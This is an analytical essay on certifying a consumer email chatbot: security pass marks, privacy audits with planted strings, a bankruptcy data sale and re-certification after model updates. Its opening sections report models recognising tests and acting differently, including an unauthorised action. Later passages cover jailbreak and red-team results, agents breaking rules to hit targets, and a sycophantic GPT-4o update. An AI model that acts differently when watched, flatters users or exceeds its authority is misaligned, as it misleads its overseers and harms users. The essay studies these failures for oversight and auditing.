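Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest.

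That measures what models can do when asked. It is much less clear whether they think about being tested unprompted, or act differently when they do. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises the conflicting evidence. Abdelnabi and Salem found that changing models' internal sense of being tested also changed their behaviour on safety tests, though by different amounts and in different directions. Knecht and colleagues found that adding or removing remarks about being tested in models' written reasoning had little or no effect on the answers. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 could largely tell tests from real use internally, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

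*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

A test can make a chatbot look better or worse than it is, and for a certifier, the more dangerous error is making it look better. When Anthropic examined the internal workings of an early version of Fable 5.1, it found cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested, never mentioned this, and behaved well. In other cases, the model apparently believed its surroundings were fake and took an unauthorised action, which could make it look worse in a test than it is.

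Most of this research concerns misconduct by the model. There is little on whether a model is more likely to catch malicious email when it detects signs of a test, so Tansy's tester would have to find out. Li and colleagues recommend reporting how recognisable a test is alongside its results, and their method needs no access to the model's internals. The tester could also ask volunteers to donate real inboxes, then remove anything sensitive and insert the attacks there. If attacks succeed 0.1% of the time in the invented inboxes and 2% of the time in the donated ones, the certifier should use the 2% figure.

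### Pass marks, grades and automatic failure

The standard needs a rule for turning these results into a decision. The simplest is a pass mark, which should apply to the top of the confidence interval so that Fellgate doesn't benefit from a small or lucky test. Suppose the limit is 0.5%. Tansy would fail with its 12 successes, because the interval reaches 0.70%, although the measured rate is 0.4%. To pass with 3,000 tries, Tansy could have at most seven successes. If the tries were independent, a chatbot with a true rate of 0.1% would pass about 99% of the time, and one with a true rate of 0.4% about 9% of the time.

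The figure of 0.5% is arbitrary and is meaningful only for the bank of attacks used in the test. When the certifier replaces old attacks with harder ones, the same chatbot will score worse. To correct for this, the certifier could keep an unchanged reference chatbot, test it against both the old and new banks, and adjust the pass mark by the difference between its two scores. Examination boards do something similar when they set a new paper.

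A pass mark based on an average also counts all successful attacks equally. A chatbot that gave a stranger a password-reset code during the test could still pass, and it would be strange to list it. The obvious alternative is to reject any product with even one severe failure.

Results under that rule depend heavily on luck. A very good chatbot with a severe failure in one try in 10,000 would fail a 3,000-try test about a quarter of the time. A chatbot that failed ten times as often would pass 5% of the time, so a company that could keep applying would have an even chance of a pass within 14 attempts. The certifier would have to count the earlier results as well. The rule also penalises companies whose testers are skilled. The stronger version of Shade broke every Claude model that Gray Swan tested in at least 35 of the 40 coding scenarios, even with extra safeguards on. A certifier that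 used that attacker and failed a product for one break would have listed none of those models.

Automatic failure makes more sense where ordinary software can prevent the harm. Tansy's mail connector can hold every message until the user presses a button, whatever the model has written. The database can block one customer from seeing another's conversations. These controls don't depend on chance as a model does, so a single failure means there is a bug, and Fellgate should fix it before anyone lists the product. The rule would also give companies a reason to take dangerous decisions away from the model. Dziemian and colleagues likewise recommend designs that limit what a model can do and keep untrusted text from controlling its actions.

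Grades can tell buyers more than either rule. In 2016 the L0pht veteran Peiter Zatko, known as Mudge, and Sarah Zatko, formerly of the National Security Agency, were grading software instead of passing or failing it. The Intercept's *A Famed Hacker Is Grading Thousands of Programs* (2016) reports that their tools had helped find flaws across 12,000 programs. Grades reward a company for improving even if it can't reach the top, and they avoid exaggerating the difference between products just above and just below a pass mark. But a shopper who sees "Bronze" may simply read it as "tested". Grades work for safes because insurers interpret them, using a safe's rating to decide how much cash a customer may keep in it.

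Email providers could interpret grades for chatbots. A grade might record how many hours the experts worked, and with what access, before they first caused a severe failure. It would resemble a safe's rating for time and tools, and would describe the effort needed to discover an attack. Schneier's objection about copying still applies once the attack is public, so the grade would have to lapse until the company fixed the flaw.

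For Tansy, it is probably best to make any failure that ordinary software should have blocked an automatic fail, apply the 0.5% limit to the attack bank, and put the experts' hours in the published report. If Tansy passes but the experts extract a fake secret after 20 hours, an email provider could let it search the inbox for messages from people the user already knows, but block its access to strangers' emails until Fellgate gets a better result.

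## Testing privacy

When an attack on Tansy succeeds, the tester can see what went wrong, but most privacy breaches are much harder to see. If Fellgate trains on conversations it promised not to use, Tansy works exactly as before and the user may never find out.

A tester outside the company can see what the app sends from a phone, what the settings appear to do and what strangers can find on the public web. Everything else requires inspection inside the company, so an outside tester may catch Fellgate breaking a privacy promise but can't confirm that it keeps one.

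| Promise | Test | Evidence needed | What stays unprovable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on my chats | Plant unique strings in accounts that haven't opted in, then look for them in training data and in the trained model | Training data, the code that selects it, training logs | That nobody trained on a copy missing from the records |
| Deletion | Delete planted conversations, then search for them after the deadline | Access to databases, logs and a restored backup | That no copy survives on a laptop or in a forgotten system |
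| Retention limits | Look for the oldest record in every store | Dates on records, logs of the deletion program | That the company disclosed every store |
| No sharing | Watch what the app and the servers send out, and compare it with the contracts | Network records, contracts, list of recipients | What a permitted recipient does with the data |
| Staff access | Ask an employee to open a planted conversation without a valid reason | Permissions, access logs, users' problem reports | That nobody photographed a screen or got round the log |

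### Planted strings and network traffic

Many of these tests use seeded accounts, which look like ordinary accounts but each contain a string found nowhere else, such as an invented surname or a random nine-digit customer number. The strings work like the fake secrets in the security test, but they may have to stay in place for months, and Fellgate mustn't know which accounts contain them.

Traffic analysis shows where the app sends data. The tester routes a phone's connection through a computer that decrypts the traffic, records it and passes it on. Many apps won't connect this way, so Fellgate may have to supply a version that will. The tester might find that the app sends the opening line of every conversation to an advertising company. But if Fellgate's servers send that line to the advertiser, the phone's traffic won't show it.

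Giving each account its own email address can help reveal that kind of sharing. If a mattress company writes to an address that only Fellgate had, somebody passed the address on or stole it. The tester learns very little if nobody writes, because most recipients of personal data never contact the person it describes.

### Private conversations in Google's results

In July 2025, Fast Company reported that Google had indexed about 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations, including some about mental health and relationships. Users who created a link to share a conversation could tick a checkbox that made it "discoverable", and smaller text explained that it could then appear in web searches. The conversations became public through this feature, not through a breach of OpenAI's servers or a leak from the model. OpenAI removed the checkbox within days and said that it had given people too many chances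 to share things by accident.

An inspection of OpenAI's databases could easily have missed this failure, because the records would have shown that each user ticked the box. To catch it, a tester has to watch people use the product. For Tansy, the tester could ask 50 volunteers to share a conversation with a friend, and then ask them who else can read it. If five answer incorrectly, the measured error rate is 10%, although with so few people the true rate could be from about 4% to 21%. Even 4% would be too high, because the feature can publish conversations about private matters such as a user's divorce.

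The tester should also share a conversation seeded with a unique string, search the web for that string a few weeks later, and check whether deleting the conversation disables the shared link. These checks cost little and require no access to Fellgate's servers.

### Checking a "do not train" switch

According to Tansy's listing, Fellgate and the model's developer train on conversations only if the user has opted in, and never on email text. Suppose the app has a switch called "Help improve Tansy", which is off by default. The tester has to check that no training happens while the switch is off.

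Before testing, the certifier has to define what counts as training. Safety filters are often models too, so a company could keep conversations out of the main model's training and still use them to train a filter. It might also make an exception for answers that users rate with a thumbs-up. The scope statement should rule out these uses or list them. It should also explain that turning the switch off affects only future training. *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* (Cao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research finding that users often assume opting out removes what a model has already learned. Reliable removal is still an unsolved problem.

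The tester then tests the switch like any other software feature. A switch that is off should stay off after an app update, and turning it off on a phone should turn it off on the website. Inside Fellgate, the tester follows the setting from the account database to the program that selects conversations for training. If that program uses a copy of the settings from the previous night, it could select conversations from someone who opted out that morning.

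A tester can use seeded accounts to check whether the whole process works. The tester creates 400 accounts, turns the switch on in 200 of them, and has one conversation in each account that includes a unique string. When Fellgate next assembles its training data, the tester searches the data for all 400 strings. Some strings from the opted-in accounts should be there. If none are, the tester can't tell from the search whether the switch works, because Fellgate may have selected none of the test conversations or removed the strings while cleaning the data.

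If Fellgate selects 5% of eligible conversations at random, about ten of the opted-in strings should appear. If the switch did nothing, the chance of all 200 of the other strings being missing would be less than 1 in 25,000, so their absence would be good evidence that the switch works. But if Fellgate selects only 0.1% of conversations, all 200 would be missing about 82% of the time even with a broken switch. The tester would then need about 3,000 conversations from accounts with the switch off to have a 95% chance of catching the fault.

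This depends on Fellgate handing over the data it used. The tester can compare the data's size and fingerprint with those in the training logs, which makes a substitution harder to hide. The model's developer also receives Tansy's conversations, so it would have to allow the same search. If it refused, the scope statement should include the refusal.

### Looking for planted strings in the model

Testing the trained model can provide evidence that doesn't depend on the company's records. The simplest test is to type the start of a seeded sentence and see whether the model completes it. If the model produces the right nine-digit number on the first try, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. But models can't repeat most of their training text, so a failure to produce the number is only weak evidence that the sentence wasn't used in training.

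Membership inference, a more sensitive test, measures the probability a model assigns to a piece of text, which is usually higher if the model trained on that text. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) explains why the usual version of the test can't prove that a commercial model trained on a particular text. To call a score suspicious, the tester needs to know what the score would have been if the model hadn't trained on the text, and nobody outside the company can retrain the model to find out. Comparing the text with something written after the model's training doesn't solve the problem, because newer text differs in other ways, such as the events it mentions.

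Random strings avoid this difficulty. Suppose the tester picks a nine-digit number at random from a billion possibilities, plants it in a conversation, and later checks where it ranks among the possibilities by the probability the model gives each. If the model never trained on the conversation, the planted number is equally likely to have any rank, so the chance that it lands in the top *k* of *N* possible numbers is at most *k/N*. It would rank in the top million out of a billion by luck at most one time in a thousand.

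The tester still has to account for the number of strings tested. With 200 of them, there is about an 18% chance that at least one reaches the top 0.1% by luck. Requiring three such strings would reduce the chance of a false accusation to roughly one in 900. The tester also needs the model's probabilities, which chatbot apps don't normally show, so the developer would have to provide them.

The choice of string affects what the test can detect. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes a trade-off between strange text, which can leave a stronger trace and so reveal the worst case, and text resembling the private data, which better reflects the risk to ordinary users. Tansy's tester should use both, especially since a program that cleans training data may remove anything that looks like gibberish.

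These methods work poorly when a company trains by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of answers that were rated highly. Such training tends to change the model's style without making it memorise particular text. *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) proposes testing for a planted habit instead of a memorised string. The auditor uploads documents containing a rare marker, asks for answers with an unusual feature, such as a particular row of emojis, and gives those answers good ratings. If the company trains on the documents along with the ratings, the model should become slightly more likely to use the emojis when the marker appears.

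Researchers tried the test on two sets of documents, training 100 models for each. Half of the models were trained on the documents, despite the rule against it. With the threshold set so that 10% of the compliant models failed, the test caught 67% of the noncompliant ones for one set and 60% for the other. The 67% figure is very uncertain, with an interval from 33% to 77%.

A certifier couldn't withdraw a listing on that evidence. Suppose one company in 20 breaks its promise and the test performs as well as it did on the first set. Out of 1,000 companies, it would flag about 34 of the 50 that broke their promise and 95 that didn't, so nearly three quarters of the flagged companies would be innocent. A negative result would lower the chance that a company had broken its promise from 5% to about 2%. The test could help a certifier choose which companies to investigate, but a negative result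 wouldn't clear a company.

The planted conversations also made up 1% of the training data. Chen and colleagues think a determined auditor could reach that share, because reinforcement learning often uses only tens of thousands of conversations. It might be possible at Fellgate, which has ten thousand users. But if a company picks its training conversations at random from a billion, the auditor would need to plant about ten million.

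To check that a "do not train" switch works, testers should rely mainly on searching the training data and inspecting the code that selects it. A test on the model that finds no sign of opted-out chats is the weakest evidence. Such tests are worth running mainly because they can occasionally reveal that a company has given the tester false records.

### Searching logs and databases

To check deletion, the tester deletes seeded conversations in the app and searches Fellgate's working systems for their strings after 30 days. After 90 days, the tester restores a backup and searches again. Copies are probably least likely to turn up in the main database, and tend to survive in error logs, search indexes and analytics systems. Tansy's memory may also hold a summary, such as "worried about her divorce", that doesn't contain the original string, so the tester should look up everything linked to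 the account.

Some copies survive for legal reasons. From May to September 2025, a US court order required OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in the *New York Times*'s copyright case. Tansy's deletion claim needs an exception for court orders and a duty to tell users about such orders where the court permits it.

Retention is easier to test. Fellgate says it deletes email text within 24 hours, so the tester can check the oldest entry in every store of email text. If any entry is more than 24 hours old, the claim is false. Finding every store is the hard part. One way is to compare Fellgate's list of stores with its cloud provider's bills, which also include storage that Fellgate's staff have forgotten about.

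To test staff access, the tester asks a support worker to open a seeded conversation whose owner hasn't reported a problem. Tansy's system should block this. The tester also samples real accesses from the log and checks that each one matches a user's report. Database administrators are a bigger problem, because they can often read conversations without the support tool and may be able to edit the log afterwards. Fellgate should send a copy of the log to a system the administrators can't change.

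### UL's privacy mark

UL Solutions already sells a check on companies' privacy claims. According to its *AI Data Privacy Marketing Claim Verification*, it verifies that the personal or confidential data used by AI models in a PC "never leaves the computer or is protected by appropriate security measures". Companies that pass can get a certificate and the UL Verified Mark. The mark isn't a safety certification. Burke (2019), then UL's director of brand and marks, explained that it covers a specific advertising claim for a limited period and that UL designed it to look different from its certification marks.

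Lenovo was the first PC maker to earn the mark for AI data privacy. UL Solutions' public record, *AI Enabled Personal and Laptop Computers*, covers Lenovo AI Now 1.x from 7 April 2025 to 6 April 2026. This assistant runs AI models on the user's own computer. The record lists eight areas the assessment considered, including consent, storage, access control and sharing. It doesn't list model training, although UL's description of the service includes checks that models don't memorise or expose sensitive information. The record gives no test results, so a buyer can't tell which data stayed on the computer and which left it with some protection.

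An assistant on a PC is fairly easy to test, because a tester can disconnect the computer and see what still works, or monitor everything it sends. Lenovo also offers optional cloud services, and says that users must consent every time cloud data is used. Tansy sends every conversation to a server, so it could never meet the first half of UL's test. The phrase "appropriate security measures" might mean only that Fellgate encrypts conversations it keeps forever.

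UL's list of areas would make a good starting point for a chatbot standard, since it covers audit logs, companies that receive data, and users' ability to delete their data. But UL's mark verifies a marketing claim, and a company has little reason to advertise its worst practice. A listing should require every company to answer the same questions about training, deletion, retention, sharing and staff access.

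### When the company changes hands

A company may be sold even if it has kept all its promises. Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It then put its assets up for sale, including the app and users' chats. The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) reports more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to minors.

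Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that Character.AI's privacy policy told users the company did not sell personal information "for monetary consideration". But the policy also allowed the company to transfer personal information if the company itself was sold. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that the company updated the policy on 1 July, while it was already trying to sell its assets. The Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies asked the company to show what earlier versions had said about a sale and how it had told users about the changes.

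State attorneys general asked for nine conditions on any sale of the platform and its data. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the standard contract the company filed for bidders in November contained none of them. The states argued that the buyer wouldn't have to follow the old privacy policy or honour requests to delete data. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Smalley that the old policy would bind a buyer, but that the buyer could change its practices if users consented. Users can hardly be expected to know whether a privacy policy still applies after a sale when lawyers disagree about it.

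Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, the winning bidder in Character.AI's sale auction, was one day old when Character.AI chose it to make the opening bid. Character.AI says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs bid over $32 million and will keep running the service. Adult users' chats will move with the platform so that these users can keep using their accounts, but under-18s' accounts and data will not. A judge is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

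The buyer in Character.AI's bankruptcy sale also gets the company's AI models, and excluding children's accounts from the sale doesn't remove what the models may have learned from them. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, notes that the company trains its models on users' interactions, and that Kentucky's attorney general has accused it of using children's disclosures without proper consent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has ordered other companies to destroy models built with improperly collected data. Jones also reports that Character.AI told the buyer it had records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied, records that a privacy tester would also want.

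Tansy's seven claims cover what Fellgate and its developer do, but not what Fellgate's successor would do. The standard should add a claim that conversations, memories and email data pass to a new owner only if the user agrees and the new owner accepts all the existing claims. The listing should lapse on the day of the sale unless the buyer has signed the certifier's contract. Requiring consent would make Fellgate less valuable to a buyer. Users who missed the request for consent would also lose their old conversations, so Fellgate should give them time to download a copy.

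The claim could still have some force in bankruptcy if Fellgate has to include it in its privacy policy, even though a certifier can't overrule a bankruptcy judge and a failing company won't care much about losing a mark. Under American bankruptcy law, if the policy in effect on the day a company files forbids the transfer of personal information to outsiders, a sale that breaks the policy needs review by a privacy ombudsman and the court's approval. The certifier should therefore watch for a company that quietly removes the claim from its policy a few months before it runs out of money.

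In 2000 the privacy certifier TRUSTe objected when Toysmart, a bankrupt online toy shop that carried its seal, tried to sell its customer list after promising never to share it. The FTC sued, and a Disney subsidiary eventually paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed. Short retention limits offer better protection, because a buyer can't acquire conversations that Fellgate has already deleted.

### Controls that don't depend on the model

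Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, examined 87 chatbot apps and found nine kinds of security and privacy control. The people they surveyed often doubted that these controls would work as promised. Most of the controls are ordinary software and work the same way whichever model generates the answers. They let users delete a conversation or account, keep a chat out of the history, opt out of training, restrict who can open a shared link and require a second login step.

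A certifier can treat these controls much like the parts of a toaster. It can record how Fellgate built them, including every data store, deletion timer, staff permission and outside recipient, as well as the encryption and access logs. It can later compare that record with the running system, as UL's inspectors do in factories. A few tries usually show whether a control works, and replacing the model needn't invalidate the result. An exception is when Fellgate rents the new model from a different developer, because email text then goes to another company with its own staff and retention rules, even though Fellgate's deletion code hasn't changed.

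Some controls depend partly on the model. Turning memory off should stop Tansy from storing new facts, which a tester can confirm in the database. While memory is on, however, the model determines when stored facts come up, and a new model may mention the user's bad back in an email to her employer. A new model may also have memorised different personal details from its training data.

A chatbot can also mislead users about its own privacy. When people asked Character.AI's chatbot whether their conversations were private, it told them that it was "a safe, confidential space" and wouldn't share anything without their permission, according to the court filing that Smalley describes. Tansy's tester should ask the chatbot who can read a conversation, wording the question a few hundred different ways, and compare the answers with the scope statement. Fellgate would need to repeat that test every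 time it changed the model or the system prompt.

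## Deciding whether a listing survives a model update

Suppose Tansy passes its security and privacy tests, and Fellgate gets a listing for release 7.2. Three weeks later, Tansy's model supplier offers a newer model that costs less and summarises long emails better. Fellgate could switch that night, but if it left the mark in the app, users would see it on a chatbot that nobody had tested.

A certifier can certify one version of a chatbot and agree in advance which changes the listing can survive. No certificate could cover whatever the company later sold under the same name. How strict the rules on changes need to be depends on how much a chatbot's behaviour shifts between versions.

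### What an update can change

The most obvious update replaces the weights, the numbers that make up the model. The company can also rewrite the system prompt, which takes minutes, or change how readily a safety filter blocks a message. It can add a connector, or let an existing one send email as well as read it.

If the product uses several models, the company can also change the routing, the rules for which model gets which request. In Anthropic's coding tests, nearly all the successful attacks came through an older model that received the requests a filter had flagged. A company could send twice as many requests to a weak model without changing any of the models.

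Users may not see a new version name when a model is updated. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. Users still saw the name GPT-4o after each update.

A company may also run two versions at once. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes how providers randomly send some users' requests to a new model and compare the results. During such a trial, two people with the same app can be using different models, and the certifier may have tested only one of them.

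### How far behaviour shifts

The best-known early measurement is Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, about the same as guessing, while GPT-3.5 got much better at it. GPT-4 also became less willing to answer sensitive questions.

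Those models are long obsolete, but one of the study's checks is still useful. Chen, Zaharia and Zou also measured how often a single version's answers differed when they repeated a question, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* gives their results as 2.8% and 7.0%. A certifier needs a figure like this for Tansy to distinguish ordinary variation from the effect of an update.

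The same review describes a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. They used the same model name both times, but the provider can point that name at newer versions. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Even a dated version name may not guarantee that the model stays the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) measured how strongly a version of GPT-4o dated August 2024 influenced another AI agent it was evaluating. The measure averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was zero in all eight runs in June. The paper infers that OpenAI silently updated the model. That is possible, but eight results of exactly zero could also mean that something in the experiment broke. Fellgate couldn't settle such a question about a model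 it rents, so a dated name in the scope statement is a poor substitute for a fingerprint.

For a listing, it matters more whether new versions are safer. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios for how often an agent breaks a rule to meet a target. The newer model broke rules less often in five families and more often in four. The rate rose by 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT, and sampling error is unlikely to explain either rise.

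*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) found a similarly uneven pattern in Google's open models. Automated attacks produced harmful content 19.0% of the time with Gemma 2, 33.7% with Gemma 3 and 12.3% with Gemma 4. The study repeated each search only three times, so the direction of the changes is more reliable than the exact figures. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that resistance to jailbreaks improved markedly from Claude Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, then mostly fell back in the next point release. Each model was also most vulnerable to a different kind of request.

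*JailMeter* (2026), however, tried 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success rates generally fell as the models got newer. Success rates could easily fall for published methods, which developers can train against, while newly invented attacks work as well as ever.

None of these studies measured malicious email, so we can't use them to predict how a new model would change Tansy's attack success rate. Attack success rates may well be falling over the long term, but a certifier has to judge a particular update, and a higher version number is poor evidence that the new version is at least as safe as the last.

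### Two updates that internal review didn't stop

Companies review their own updates, and a certifier might hope to rely on that. Two incidents in spring 2025 show how such reviews fail.

On 24 April, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT very sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had done well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it first seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company released the update because of the good results.

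OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the problem. The update made new use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model handled memory and fresh data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but together they seem to have weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it started a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Despite this fast recovery, ChatGPT's users had spent several days with a version that had passed its checks.

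At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone at xAI changed the system prompt of the Grok bot on X. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that this person bypassed xAI's review process. According to the company statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, the change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa.

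xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). After the May incident, the company promised stricter checks and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock, and it began publishing the system prompts. Publication helps outsiders only if the chatbot is using the published text, which a certifier could confirm by comparing fingerprints of the published and deployed prompts.

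Neither incident involved stolen data, but an edit that can insert a political opinion can just as easily remove Tansy's instruction to treat commands in emails as untrusted.

### Ending the listing at every update

The strictest rule is that a listing covers only the exact version the certifier tested and ends as soon as the company changes anything. UL Solutions already describes its AI certificates as specific to one version. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* similarly calls it unsafe to apply the last release's assessment to a point upgrade. The rule is easy to apply because the certifier only has to compare the current version's fingerprint with that of the tested version.

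Unfortunately, this rule discourages repairs. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak by changing Copilot's defences, and that change would have ended any listing Copilot held under the rule, even though it made Copilot safer. A company that wanted to keep its listing would have a reason to leave a known vulnerability open until the next scheduled test.

Supporters of the rule could reply that companies should release their changes in batches a few times a year. If only model updates needed testing, five a year would cost $2 million at the $400,000 a test assumed for the common fund. A company of OpenAI's size could easily afford that, but Fellgate couldn't. Urgent repairs would also need an exception, because attackers won't wait for the next scheduled release, and somebody would have to decide which changes qualify.

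### Minor and major changes

Certifiers under the Common Criteria scheme have for years had to decide whether a certificate survives a change to the product. In December 2025, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) added legal definitions of minor and major changes to the scheme's European version, the EUCC. A minor change "does not adversely impact the assurance expressed in the EUCC certificate", while a major change *may* do so. A change is therefore major if the developer can't rule out an adverse impact on that assurance.

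The developer first writes an impact analysis report, listing each change, identifying the evidence it affects and arguing that the change is minor or major. The certifier decides whether to accept that conclusion. If the change is minor, the certifier publishes a short maintenance report and the old certificate also covers the new version. If it is major, a laboratory evaluates the product again, reusing earlier results that still apply.

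CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), the international rules for this procedure, warns against judging a change by its size, because a tiny change may have far-reaching effects on security and a sweeping one may have none. A bug fix could be either kind. Minor changes can also add up to a major one, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. IPA, the agency that runs Japan's scheme, therefore tells developers who have had several changes accepted to compare the new version with the one originally certified, as well as with the last one.

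Most of this would transfer well to chatbots, but the impact analysis wouldn't. An engineer can often trace which functions use a changed piece of code and show that the rest are unaffected. That isn't possible with a retrained model, because a change to the weights can affect any answer. Under the European definition, new weights would always be a major change. For a smaller edit, such as a new paragraph in the system prompt, Fellgate would have to support its argument with test results.

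### Approving changes in advance

A certifier could approve a company's method of making changes instead of judging each change after the company proposes it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, does this for some AI products. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA's rules are designed for devices that stay largely the same after approval, but AI devices often don't. A manufacturer that wants to retrain its scan-reading software would normally have to go back to the FDA.

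A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get permission in advance to change a device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effect they should have. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device.

The FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) explains how a manufacturer should use the approved plan. The manufacturer first checks whether the plan specifies the change. If so, it checks whether it followed the plan's methods and whether the modified device met the plan's performance criteria. If all three conditions hold, it can release the change and keep a record. Otherwise, it has to follow the ordinary rules, which may mean a new application.

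Baumhardt (2025) notes in *Small Change* that the FDA wants a plan to list a limited number of specific modifications. A company can't use a plan to get general permission to improve its product. The FDA also approves each plan with a particular version of the product, so a company that makes a significant change outside the plan needs a new plan too.

American rules also guard against gradual decline. Many American devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device. If that earlier device had a change plan, the new device must be equivalent to the version before any changes under the plan. Japan's rule on repeated changes serves the same purpose.

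For Tansy, a plan might cover edits to the system prompt's tone and updates to the filters' lists of known attacks. Before each release, Fellgate would give the certifier access to a copy of the new version, and the certifier's software would run the attack bank against it overnight. Under the American plans the manufacturer does its own testing, but here the certifier would do it because Fellgate mustn't see the attacks.

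The GPT-4o update is a difficult case for this approach. OpenAI had a process and followed it, and the test results were good, so a certifier who had approved the process would in effect have approved the release. A plan with fixed limits wouldn't have helped either, because none of the limits would have covered sycophancy.

The problem is less severe for a security listing, which covers only a few claims and has a test for each. A certifier can also learn from the testers whom OpenAI overruled. The plan could say that a change loses its automatic approval and goes to the certifier if any of Fellgate's testers records a security or privacy concern.

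Grok's case calls for a technical control. The software that runs Tansy should refuse to load a system prompt unless two authorised employees have signed it electronically. The certifier can test this by asking one employee to try to change the prompt without a second signature. If the attempt succeeds even once, Tansy should automatically fail, as with its other software controls.

Most makers of AI devices have not used the American plans so far, according to research by Dabek and colleagues reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Plans are optional, and a company that rarely changes its product has little need for one. A chatbot company would have a much stronger reason to write one, because it would otherwise have to go back to the certifier every few weeks.

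### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act combines approval in advance with a test of each change's effects. For the systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants, a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. According to CERRE, a modification is substantial if the original assessment didn't foresee or plan for it and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed.

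This gives companies an incentive to foresee as much as possible. CERRE points out that a provider can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment, since a broad one will cover more later changes. Fellgate could be tempted to write "improvements to the model" in its plan and never return to the certifier. The FDA's insistence on a few specific changes is the better rule.

Most chatbots fall outside this part of the Act. CERRE observes that general-purpose systems usually lack an initial assessment to compare later versions against. A listing would supply one. There is also little practical experience with the Act to draw on yet. In June 2026 CERRE was still waiting for official guidelines on substantial modification, and Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high-risk AI systems* reports that the duties for systems like the recruitment software will now start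 on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026.

CERRE also gives a hospital example that should worry anyone who rents a model. One AI system scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that score to decide how sensitive a ward alarm should be. The first system's maker releases an update, allowed by its change plan, that makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm's maker calibrated it on the old scores, so it may now work less well even though it hasn't changed. Tansy's filters could fail in the same way if Fellgate had tuned them to the old model's behavior. The developer's change plan for its model therefore can't replace Fellgate's plan for Tansy.

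### A listing that changes with the test results

A more ambitious proposal is to test the chatbot continuously and have a web page list it as "current" as long as the latest results are good enough. Unlike a paper certificate, the page could reflect a change made the day before. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends continuous testing with a fixed set of scenarios, because a newer model may be less safe, though it doesn't propose a listing.

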